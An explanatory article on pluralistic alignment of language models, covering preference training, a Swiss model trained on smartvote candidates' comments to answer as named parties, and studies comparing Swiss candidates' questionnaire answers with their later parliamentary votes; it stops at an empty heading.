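# Stated and enacted political positions as training data for pluralistic AI alignment

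## What pluralistic alignment is and why candidates' answers are used for it

Pluralistic alignment means training or steering an AI system so that it can represent people's differing values rather than a single average. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Politics is a natural place to try it because people disagree in public and politicians leave records of their positions. Several research groups have used the answers that parties and candidates give to questionnaires before elections as training data. The winners then vote on laws, and some of their votes contradict their answers.

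### Training on examples and on preferences

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers run the model over a very large text collection and adjust its numerical weights until it predicts the next word, or part of a word, well. A good predictor is not automatically helpful or truthful, as Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest version, each example pairs a request with a good answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to similar requests.

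Other methods use comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the best-known one. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned a language model on them. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 requests. The team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

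Later methods, such as direct preference optimization, leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimization takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) uses comments by Swiss candidates to build these pairs, which shows that they don't have to come from paid raters. The preferred answer is a comment from the party named in the request, and the rejected answer is a comment from another party.

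A model's behavior depends heavily on whose preferences it is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

### How pooling flattens disagreement

Reward models usually rest on a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at

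P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Each answer gets one score, whoever is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the consequences in *Distributional Preference Learning*, using the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content and 20% prefer the grant information. The scores that best fit the pooled comparisons put the other content ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training then pushes the chatbot towards that content in every conversation, including those with students who need the grant. The data don't record that the majority gains only a little from this while the minority loses a lot.

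They also proved that when a reward model has no information about who made each comparison, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity borrowed from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. Pooling comparisons therefore amounts to holding an election, and raters can gain by misreporting what they want.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed the effect on a small model in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their training data for film reviews combined a majority who cared about positive sentiment with a minority who cared about brevity. The model trained on the pooled data wrote very positive reviews and ignored brevity. They also proved a lower bound on the shortfall for a group, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

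### Three forms of pluralism

A model can represent many views in several senses, and it may succeed in one while failing in another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three senses, and most later work uses its terms. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

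- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. On the streets question that might mean expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The term comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
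- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority and sticks to it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, repeated runs should come out close to 50, 30 and 20.

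Each form of pluralistic alignment has a weakness. Presenting the range of reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a range drawn too widely gives fringe positions false balance. Steering a model by a broad label, such as a nationality or a party, can stereotype the people in that group. Matching a population's views reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

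A model can also match the overall average while being badly wrong about the groups within it. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities still gets the correct overall figure of 0.5.

Standard fine-tuning appears to damage distributional pluralism in particular. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers to an international opinion survey were from those of real respondents, before and after alignment training. On a scale where zero is a perfect match, the distance to American respondents' answers grew from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Meta's Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. The distance grew in almost every comparison they ran.

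In one family of models, Ziaei (2026) found that the loss of variety occurs in the first stage of fine-tuning, when the model is trained on example answers. For *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, she gave models descriptions of people from twelve countries and had them answer World Values Survey questions as those people. She then divided the spread of the models' answers by the spread of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect match. The pre-trained model scored 1.22, which is somewhat too spread out. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.59, while accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point.

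Further training on the survey itself produced her most accurate model but also one of the narrowest, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with survey data. Its answers had half the spread of human answers overall and 11% of it for Nigeria. Making the model's choice of words more random barely helped.

Despite this narrowing, a model can still distinguish the main political camps, though it may make everyone within a camp sound alike. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), a study of simulated Chilean and other publics, found that models could recover the salient divisions even though the variance among simulated people was at most 10.5% of the variance among real people in the main comparisons.

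Methods that aim at the whole distribution now exist, though Sorensen and colleagues knew of none in 2024. Models trained with the method in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) had the best-calibrated probabilities in 9 of 15 comparisons with pre-trained and conventionally fine-tuned versions. Any such method still needs data that shows the disagreement and who holds which view.

### Voting advice applications

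Election questionnaires supply this kind of data. A voting advice application is a website that asks voters and parties or candidates the same policy questions, then shows each voter which parties or candidates agree with them most. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer match voters with parties. Switzerland's smartvote also matches them with individual candidates.

The Swiss site works as follows, according to smartvote's *Frequently asked questions*. Staff collect suggestions from parties, interest groups, citizens and the media, choose questions in several rounds and test the wording. They favour topics on which many candidates differ. Candidates answer a few weeks before the election and must complete the whole questionnaire to appear in the results. Visitors then answer the same questions and can make any of them count double or half. The site adds up the distances between the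 two sets of answers, question by question, and ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest. (Until 2025 it used straight-line distance, as smartvote's *Voting recommendation* explains, so the percentages from before and after the change are not directly comparable.)

Many candidates and voters use these sites. More than 4,900 candidates, 85% of those standing, completed the questionnaire for the 2023 Swiss federal elections, and about one voter in five used the site. In Denmark, around 60% of the electorate use at least one such site at a general election (Jensen, Isotalo and Tromborg, 2026, *Exploring Their Options*).

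For someone building a model, the attraction lies in the format:

- Everyone answers the same questions, so a difference between two answers reflects the people and not the wording.
- Each answer has a named author and a party label. The missing information in the Pell Grant example, who prefers what, is part of the record.
- Many answers come with written reasons. Each item in the German and Dutch data contains a party, a statement, a label (agree, neutral or disagree) and a rationale, as Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Polistemics*, a test of chatbots as sources of election information.
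- There is a lot of it, already sorted. The Wahl-O-Mat data for four German federal elections contain 4,788 labelled positions from 64 parties, by the count in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026). An earlier Swiss collection, *X-Stance* (2020), has answers from 7,581 people.

Candidates' written reasons are useful because they can express views that models' answers rarely do. In ordinary preference training, people choose among answers that a model wrote, and models write much the same things, so people may not be offered an answer they agree with. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. When they drew four answers from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained even one that expressed traditional values. A candidate's comment avoids this problem because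 a person who holds the view wrote it, or at least put their name to it.

Questionnaires also suit the modelling of individuals, which was the aim of *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026). Age, sex and region are poor stand-ins for a person's opinions, and long interviews cost too much to conduct at scale. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates on 48 smartvote answers and tested it on 12 others. Their best set-up scored about 71 out of 100, where random guessing scores 50, so the 48 answers provided useful information about a candidate's other opinions but not enough to reproduce them faithfully.

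The same data can serve all three forms of pluralism, but not equally well. Together, the parties' positions on a question give a rough Overton window. The party label can be used to steer a model, although candidates' positions don't always match their parties'. *Improving issue representation with candidate-level voting advice applications* (Germann, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.60 between the two in a Welsh application. The data are least suited to distributional pluralism, because candidates are not a random sample of voters.

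### Stated and enacted positions

All of these answers are stated positions, meaning what a person, party or model claims to favour, for example in a questionnaire. An enacted position is the side someone takes when the choice has consequences. For a politician, the clearest example is a roll-call vote, in which a parliament records each member's choice by name. Some parliaments usually record votes only by party, which still shows the party's enacted position.

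Votes can be turned into data as easily as answers can. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) codes each party's vote on a motion as 1 for and −1 against, with 0 for abstentions in Spain. It keeps only the clauses that propose an action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. A vote coded this way doesn't include an explanation from the person who cast it.

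To compare the two records, researchers look for matched items, questionnaire questions for which a nearly identical proposal later came to a vote. Congruence is the share of those items on which answer and vote point the same way:

congruence = matching pairs / all matched pairs

Take an invented member of parliament with five matched items.

| Proposal | Answer before the election | Vote in parliament | Match |
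|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the retirement age | No | Against | Yes |
| Ban new oil heating | Rather yes | Against | No |
| Extend parental leave | Yes | For | Yes |
| Increase military spending | Rather no | Against | Yes |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | Yes | For | Yes |

Four of the five pairs match, so congruence is 4/5, or 80%. The formula treats "rather yes" like "yes", so the one mismatch counts in full even though it falls on a weak answer. Abstentions need a separate rule. If the member had abstained on the voting age, congruence would be 3/4 (75%) with the item dropped and 3/5 (60%) with it counted as a mismatch. A member who voted by tossing a coin would average 50%, so the natural baseline for comparison is 50% rather than zero.

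This quantity differs from the match percentage on a voting advice site. Smartvote warns its users that a 70% match does not mean the same answer on 70% of the questions. Germann and colleagues also use the word "congruence", but they mean the fit between a voter and a candidate.

A mismatch between a candidate's answer and a later vote doesn't prove that the candidate lied. Political theorists disagree about what elected members owe their voters. On one view, which Jane Mansbridge named promissory representation, voters choose candidates based on their promises, and members should keep those promises or explain why they changed position. On the older trustee view, which Edmund Burke put to the voters of Bristol in 1774, members owe voters their judgment and should change their minds when the facts or arguments require it. The member in the table may have learned that the heating ban would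 hurt poor households, disliked a clause in the bill, or given way to the party, and congruence is the same in each case.

The mismatch between candidates' answers and their later votes matters for training a model, whatever its cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind preference training: people have preferences, the rating task captures them, and combining the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Work on pluralistic alignment has mostly challenged the third. Researchers can examine the second by studying politicians, who first answer a questionnaire and then vote in public on some of the same proposals. How often do their answers and votes agree? If a model learns only from the answers, does it learn the politics they vote for in office or the politics they campaigned on?

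## A language model trained on Swiss candidates' comments

In 2024 Stammbach and colleagues built a language model that answers political questions as a member of whichever Swiss party the user names. They trained it on comments that candidates had written for smartvote. The models they used are now old, but later researchers still cite and test their method.

Stammbach and colleagues began by asking ChatGPT to speak for several Swiss parties on whether the state should do more to promote equal opportunities in education. It gave almost the same answer for the centre-left Social Democrats (SP), the centre-right Liberals (FDP) and the right-wing People's Party (SVP), saying that the state should do more, for example by offering tuition vouchers to pupils from low-income families. The researchers judged that this answer matched the SP's position well but the other two parties' positions poorly.

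### The comments

The 2023 smartvote questionnaire had 75 questions, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025). Sixty were about specific policies and offered four answers: yes, rather yes, rather no and no. Seven were about general values, and eight were about whether to spend more or less on parts of the federal budget. Voters could also take a 30-question version. A total of 3,926 candidates took part in 2019, and 4,983 did in 2023.

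Candidates can add a comment of up to 500 characters to each answer. One candidate who wanted the state to provide more money to reduce health insurance premiums wrote that it has to do far more about growing poverty. A supporter of seeking a free trade agreement with the United States argued that Switzerland ought to have one with its second most important trading partner, while an opponent thought such agreements put the quality of Swiss products at risk.

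Stammbach and colleagues collected 102,736 comments on 217 questions from the national elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. About three-quarters are in German, most of the rest are in French, and 2% are in Italian. Each comment comes with 33 attributes of its author, including party, canton, age, profession and favourite films. Commenting is optional, so the parties are unevenly represented. The party with the most comments supplied 15,589, and the party with the tenth most supplied 3,595.

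Some comments don't reveal which side their author took. One candidate, asked whether to cut welfare benefits for large families and young adults, wrote only that it was important to look at the people concerned individually. *X-Stance*, the earlier collection from the same site, excludes about a fifth of the comments, including those that began with "but" and so made little sense without the answer they qualified. Stammbach and colleagues mention dropping only comments of fewer than five words. Vague comments are a bigger problem for their model than for a human reader, because their training data leave out the candidate's "yes" or "no" and the model has to learn a party's position from the comments alone.

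### From comments to training pairs

Each training request describes the model as a helpful Swiss policy adviser who belongs to a given party and replies in a given language, then asks for its opinion on a question. If the party is the Greens, the language is German and the question is about the free trade agreement, the preferred answer is a comment on that question that a Green candidate wrote in German. The rejected answer is a German comment on the same question by a candidate from any other party.

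This procedure selects comments by party, regardless of which side the two candidates took. A Social Democrat's comment against the agreement can therefore be the rejected answer paired with a Green's comment against it. Stammbach and colleagues consider this a strength because it separates comments that may differ only in nuance. It could also teach the model to exaggerate the differences between allied parties, but they did not test this.

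The training method does not treat disagreement within a party differently. If one Green in five supports the agreement, about one in five of the preferred Green answers will support it. A single reply from the trained model will usually express the majority view, but many replies to the same request might show some of the disagreement.

The final model uses only two of the 33 attributes, party and language. The researchers tried without success to add others in early experiments, which used a different base model and training method. The request doesn't contain a year, so a comment from 2015 and one from 2023 count equally as the party's view.

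They kept 14 questions out of training, seven for development and seven for the final test. All 14 came from the 2023 questionnaire and had not appeared in 2015 or 2019. The evaluations therefore test whether the model can extend a party's outlook to an issue with no comments in the training data.

### The training objective

The researchers first tried direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the resulting models did not write satisfactory answers. They settled on odds ratio preference optimization, a method that Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced in *ORPO*. It combines ordinary fine-tuning and the comparison of answers in one step:

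L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

Training minimizes L. The first part, L_SFT, is the usual fine-tuning loss, −log P(preferred), which rewards imitating the preferred comment. P is the probability that the model gives to a comment, averaged over its word pieces so that long comments aren't penalized for their length.

The second part depends on the odds of each comment, odds = P / (1 − P), and on the ratio between them:

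OR = odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)

L_OR = −log σ(log OR) = log(1 + 1/OR)

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If both comments are equally probable, OR is 1 and L_OR is log 2, or 0.69. If P is 0.2 for the preferred comment and 0.1 for the rejected one, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, OR is 2.25 and L_OR falls to 0.37. If P for the preferred comment then rises to 0.4, OR is 6 and L_OR is 0.15. The corrections shrink as OR grows, so training concentrates on pairs where the model does not yet clearly favor the preferred comment.

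The number λ sets the weight of the comparison. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. In the middle case above, L_SFT is 1.61 and the comparison adds only 0.04 when λ is 0.1. The model learns mainly by imitation, with a small push away from the other parties.

Hong and colleagues also showed why imitation alone can fall short. When they fine-tuned a small model only on preferred answers, the probability of the rejected answers rose too. The two kinds of answer shared a subject and a style, and ordinary fine-tuning does not penalize the rejected kind. Rival candidates' comments on the same question are just as similar in subject and style.

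The base model was a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The researchers kept those weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA that reduces the computing power needed.

### Results against ChatGPT

On equal opportunities in education, the trained model generated a different answer for each party. The answer for the SP was that equal opportunities are the foundation of the state. The answer for the centrist party Die Mitte supported funding, but not only for low-income families. The answer for the FDP was that schools are the cantons' responsibility, and the answer for the SVP was that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution.

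To measure this variety, the researchers compared the answers each model gave for different parties on the same question. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. The trained model averaged 0.24, roughly half of ChatGPT 3.5's average. A low score shows that the answers differ, but it doesn't show whether any of them is right.

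A second measure, MAUVE, looks at closeness to the candidates' own writing. It uses another language model to represent two collections of text as numbers and estimates how far the collections overlap. Higher scores are better. These are the scores on the 14 questions kept out of training:

| Model | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, no examples in the request | 0.16 |
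| ChatGPT 3.5, no examples | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned by imitation only | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, with a few examples | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, trained with the odds ratio method | 0.64 |

Training the model to compare answers accounts for much of the gain, since the same base model reached only 0.38 by imitation. But adding a few examples to the prompt doubled ChatGPT's score without any training, and the researchers did not try this with GPT-4o, the strongest model they compared. MAUVE scores also depend on matching the length and tone of the candidates' comments. Those comments are short and blunt, unlike a chatbot's default style, so part of the improvement is probably style.

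Human judgement is better evidence on the content. An annotator with a Swiss degree in political science compared replies from two models on each of 200 examples, and preferred the trained model's reply in around 60% of the comparisons that included it. To check the annotator's choices, the research team and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed 40 examples at length and agreed on a verdict for each. The annotator's agreement with these verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.55, or 0.84 without ties.

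The team then sorted the reasons for the decisions in which the trained model took part, leaving out ties:

- In 35 cases the losing answer was inaccurate. The trained model won 60% of these.
- In 27 cases the losing answer was less nuanced. The trained model won 44%.
- In 6 cases there was another fault, such as bad grammar. The trained model won half.

That makes about 36 wins in 68 decisions, or 53%, which is lower than the overall 60% (the two figures may treat ties differently). The trained model won about 21 of the 35 accuracy cases and lost the other 14 because its own answer was inaccurate. Tossing a coin 35 times would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The human evaluation is therefore only weak evidence in the model's favour, and most of the evidence for the method comes from the two automatic measures.

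All of these are averages across parties, and they could hide poor performance for some.

### Balanced overviews

A model that can answer as each party would can also help present the whole debate, which turns steerable pluralism into something like Overton pluralism. The trained model answers a question once for every party, and GPT-4o then summarises the answers in a single text.

The education question illustrates this. When ChatGPT supplied the party answers, the summary described a "broad consensus" that the state should do more and said tutoring vouchers were popular across the political spectrum. When the trained model supplied them, the summary described a disagreement. Some parties wanted more state involvement from early education onwards, others left the matter to the cantons, and some thought existing opportunities were sufficient and wanted to concentrate on integration.

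The second summary is clearly closer to Swiss politics, but it is a single example and the researchers did not score any others. It also refers to "some parties" and "others" without naming them, so a voter can't tell whether a view belongs to the largest party or a small one, even though party labels were the main thing the training data provided. A general-purpose chatbot writes the final text, so its own leanings can reappear there.

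### What "more accurate" means

Stammbach and colleagues conclude that their model produces more accurate party viewpoints than ChatGPT. They judged accuracy by asking one annotator to choose the reply that most closely reflected the candidates' comments and fitted what the annotator knew of the party's position, including its mainstream line. They did not compare replies with votes in parliament. The annotator presumably knew something of how the parties vote, so votes may have influenced the judgments indirectly.

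This standard is sensible for a model meant to convey what parties say, but weaker for a user who wants to know what a party will do in office. Swiss members of parliament vote in line with roughly 85% of their matched answers, so a model that imitated a member's answers perfectly would still be wrong about roughly one such vote in seven. Candidates also have reasons to adjust their answers. In simulations by Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, some parties appeared up to four times as often in smartvote's recommendations when their candidates softened every answer, for example from "yes" to "rather yes".

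Most of the people who wrote the comments never vote on laws in parliament. The 4,983 participants in 2023 were competing for the 200 seats of the National Council, the larger chamber, so at least 96% of them did not win one. In training, a comment from a candidate with no chance of winning counts as much as one from a party leader. If the candidates who reach parliament hold different views from the rest of their party's list, the model will reflect the views of the whole list rather than those of the elected members.

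Researchers could still test such a model against party-level votes. They would ask it about proposals that later came before parliament, classify each answer as for or against, and compare it with how most of the party's members voted. Classifying is easy when the model writes that incentives are not enough and bans are needed, but harder when it writes "The cantons are responsible for providing schools", which implies opposition to federal action without stating it.

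### Later models trained on political texts

In 2026, Berdoz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates and compared how well several training methods predict which side a candidate takes. With the odds ratio method and the settings that Stammbach and colleagues had used, the models based on Llama 3.1 8B gave the candidate's real answer to 59% of questions outside the training set. With two other base models, the figures were 39% and 36%, while guessing would give 50%. Training by imitation alone gave 65% to 71%.

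This result shows that a method can be good at reproducing how candidates write but bad at predicting their answers. It is not a direct test of the 2024 model, because that model learned from about 93,000 comments rather than 48 yes-or-no answers per person, and because nobody adjusted the settings to the new task.

The most accurate method, which was correct 71% to 74% of the time, added a stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on arguments for and against each policy, written by another language model. The model then produced a group of attempts at each question, each with a short rationale and a choice. An attempt received up to one point for following the required format and one point for matching the candidate's real answer, and it lost points if the rationale strayed from a set length. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's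 average more likely.

Models of left-wing Swiss candidates were more accurate than models of centrist and right-wing ones. Berdoz and colleagues suspected that the base model's own left-leaning tendencies were the cause. To test this, they reversed every answer in the data, which turned right-wing candidates into artificial left-wing ones, and trained again. Models of the reversed right-wing candidates were more accurate than before, but still less accurate than models of the original left-wing ones, so something in the answers themselves may also make right-wing positions harder to learn. The trained models were also too moderate for both left-wing and right-wing candidates, so a pluralistic system built this way would understate how far apart the parties are.

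Larger models may need no training for this task. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) prompted models with 60 of a politician's smartvote answers and had them predict the same politician's view of seven general statements, such as whether the free market benefits everyone in the long term. They tested this on 192 politicians elected in 2023, again scoring the predictions against stated answers. Llama 3.1 was right 64% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 89% with 405 billion. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 62%.

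Other groups have trained models on parliamentary speeches. Chalkidis and Brandl, in *Llama meets EU*, fine-tuned a model on the speeches of individual party groups in the European Parliament and measured its political leaning with a voting advice questionnaire. *ParliaBench* (2025) covers models that write parliamentary speeches. Each training example includes the speaker's party and the party's place on the left–right spectrum. A speech is closer to a vote than a campaign comment is, because the speaker holds office and is often discussing the bill under debate. But it is still a statement, and a member can speak against a bill and then vote for it.

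In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) tested whether a model trained to lean left or right in one language also does so in others. They took English-language party manifestos from seven countries, in which coders had already labelled each sentence by topic. Two annotators used smartvote's descriptions of eight policy issues, such as a restrictive migration policy, to decide which topics count for or against each issue. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each of two small models, with 20,000 examples per version. Each example included a question about whether the model agreed with one manifesto sentence. The preferred answer for the left-leaning version was to agree with left-wing sentences and disagree with right-wing ones, and the reverse for the right-leaning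 version.

Weeber and colleagues used the questionnaires only to test the models, with 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They put each statement to the models in 72 different wordings, 30 times each, to make sure they were measuring a stable position and not a reaction to phrasing.

The training was entirely in English, but the models' positions moved by similar amounts in all five languages. They moved further when trained to the right, because both models leaned left to begin with. The only significant difference between languages was in one model, on the welfare state, after training to the right. The trained models were also less reliable, with 87% of their French answers usable, compared with 98% for the untrained models. When the models had to write short opinionated texts, even the versions trained to the right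 still leaned left on most issues, though less than the others. Answers to agree-or-disagree questions may therefore overstate how much training changes what a model writes.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* describes a way to shift a model's political views in several languages at once without retraining it. The method changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

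This kind of transfer from German would help a Swiss model answer in Italian, because only about 2% of the comments are in Italian and a model could hardly learn the parties' positions from those alone. But a party's Italian-speaking section may disagree with its German-speaking colleagues, and the model could then give the German speakers' view in Italian. Stammbach and colleagues did not report separate results by language, and Weeber and colleagues trained only in English, so how much carries over from German to Italian remains untested.

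## Swiss candidates' answers compared with their votes in parliament

The closest check on the smartvote comments as training data is to compare candidates' questionnaire answers with their later votes in parliament. Political scientists have made this comparison for members elected to the Swiss National Council in 2003 and 2007. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner first made it in *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, a 2009 working paper that became a journal article in 2010. Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz refined the analysis in *Keeping Promises* (2014) and added the Netherlands.

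Both teams found that about 85% of votes matched the member's earlier answer. Most of the mismatches seem to come from the small group of answers that conflicted with the position the member's party took when the proposal reached parliament.

### How the researchers matched answers with votes

Members of the National Council have considerable freedom to vote in line with the answers they gave as candidates. Voters can choose candidates from several parties and give a favourite two votes, so candidates benefit from having a personal profile. A party's cantonal sections select its candidates, and the national leadership has little say. The largest parties govern together without a binding coalition agreement, and parliament cannot dismiss the government during its four-year term. Party leaders therefore have less need to enforce discipline than leaders in countries where losing a vote can bring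 down a government.

The questionnaire had 70 questions in 2003 and 73 in 2007. About 70% of the members elected in 2003 had answered it, and 93.5% of those elected in 2007. Schwarz and colleagues searched the parliamentary record up to mid-2009 for votes on proposals identical or nearly identical to those in the questionnaire. They found matches for 34 questions, 15 from 2003 and 19 from 2007. These cover some of the best-known disputes of the period, such as joining the European Union, a minimum wage, legal cannabis, adoption by same-sex couples and a ban on building minarets.

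The researchers compared each questionnaire only with votes in the parliamentary term that followed it, so an answer was at most four years old when the vote took place. The exceptions are five items that parliament voted on shortly before an election, which the researchers compared with answers to that election's questionnaire. Those five pairs show whether a sitting member was consistent at one point in time, but not what a candidate does after winning a seat.

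A questionnaire answer has four possible values and a vote has three, so the researchers needed a rule for comparing them. Schwarz and colleagues used this one:

| Answer before the election | Voted for | Voted against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or rather yes | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| No or rather no | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |

If a member missed the vote or had not answered the questionnaire, the pair was left blank. This produced 4,944 pairs from 254 members. (There are more than 200 because the data span two terms and include members who replaced others.)

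Fivaz and colleagues left abstentions out, which reduced the data to 4,800 pairs. Counting abstentions as mismatches would also be defensible, because smartvote makes candidates take a side on every question. A member who later abstains has therefore retreated from a public position, though without voting for the other side.

### How often answers and votes agreed

Schwarz and colleagues put overall congruence at "some 85 percent", and Fivaz and colleagues at 86.3%. The parties differ much more than the two studies do:

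| Party | Abstentions count as mismatches | Abstentions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (SP), left | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| Greens, left | 89.4% | 93.7% |
| People's Party (SVP), right | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| Liberals (FDP), centre-right | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| Christian Democrats (CVP), centre | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The first column averages the scores of a party's members, while the second pools all their votes. The average of the first column, weighted by the number of votes, is about 84%, slightly less than the rounded 85% in the text. The treatment of abstentions seems to explain the whole gap between the studies. If the 144 pairs missing from the later data were all abstentions, counting them as mismatches would lower the figure from 86.3% to 83.8%.

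Christian Democrats thus voted differently from their answers roughly one time in four, and Social Democrats less than one time in ten. Schwarz and colleagues link this to how the Swiss parliament forms majorities. The left, the right and the centre each had roughly 30% of the vote, and there was no fixed coalition. The centre parties usually decided whether a proposal passed, by siding with the left or the right. Members who have to negotiate a majority, whom Schwarz and colleagues call trustees, will often vote for something other than what the questionnaire described.

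Individual members' scores are a poor basis for ranking politicians by honesty, because each rests on only about 19 votes. The scores ranged from 50% for the lowest-scoring Christian Democrat and Liberal to 100% for one or more Social Democrats. If every Social Democrat had the same 90.7% chance of voting in line with any given answer, then with about 21 votes each, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. The actual figure was 6.1. The spread among Christian Democrats was also no wider than luck would produce.

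The regressions in the later study are consistent with this. Using a model with no explanatory factors, Fivaz and colleagues estimated how much congruence varied between members, parties and questions. The variance was 0.00 between members, 0.37 between parties and 0.34 between questions. There is therefore little sign that some members were generally more faithful to their answers than colleagues in the same party, but some questions were much more likely than others to end in a mismatch.

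### What made a mismatch more likely

Both teams used logistic regression, a method for outcomes with two values, which estimates the influence of each factor while holding the others constant. If *p* is the probability that a vote matches the answer, the basic model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

When 85% of votes match, the odds p / (1 − p) are 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 matches for every mismatch. Each *x* is a factor, such as whether the member already sat in parliament before the election, and its coefficient *b* is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Raising *e* to the power of *b* gives the number that multiplies the odds. In the earlier study, the coefficient for sitting members is 0.29, and e^0.29 is about 1.3, so their odds of a match were about a third higher than newcomers'. That raises a probability of 85% to 88%.

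| Factor | Schwarz and colleagues | Fivaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer conflicts with the party line | −3.69 (odds divided by 40) | −3.98 (odds divided by 54) |
| Full answer, compared with a weak one | not included | 1.26 (odds times 3.5) |
| Parliament published the vote by name | 0.46 (odds times 1.6) | not included |
| Member already sat in parliament | 0.29 (odds times 1.3) | 0.20 (not significant) |
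| Core issue for the party | 0.26 (odds times 1.3) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Member of a centre party | −0.41 (odds times 0.66) | negative, on another scale |

Age, sex and language made no difference in either study. It also didn't matter whether the vote could change the law directly or only asked the government to consider something. Fivaz and colleagues found some sign that members from the smallest cantons kept their answers more often, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm this.

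The effects of experience and core issues are less certain than they appeared in the earlier study, because neither was statistically significant in the later one. For core issues, the results may differ because the studies measured them differently. Schwarz and colleagues had no direct information on what each party cared about, so they counted as core the three policy areas in which its candidates gave the most similar answers. Fivaz and colleagues used experts' ratings of how important each area was to the party.

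Publishing votes has a larger effect, raising an 85% probability of a match to about 90%. The council recorded every vote electronically, but at the time it published only about a third with members' names. Members knew in advance which votes would appear, so the prospect of publicity may have kept them to their answers. The cause could also run the other way. Parliament publishes some votes automatically and others because at least 30 members ask for it, and members may ask when they plan to keep a promise and want voters to see it. The regression doesn't separate these two cases.

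The conclusion of *Keeping Promises* mistakenly states that members of centre parties are more likely to vote as they answered, when the chapter's own figures show that they are less likely to. Another version of the regression compares each party with the Christian Democrats after controlling for party conflict and preference strength. Social Democrats and Greens had about twice the Christian Democrats' odds of voting in line with a comparable answer. The People's Party did not differ reliably from the Christian Democrats, even though it is at the right-wing end of the spectrum, so distance from the centre can't fully explain a party's high congruence.

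### The effect of the party line

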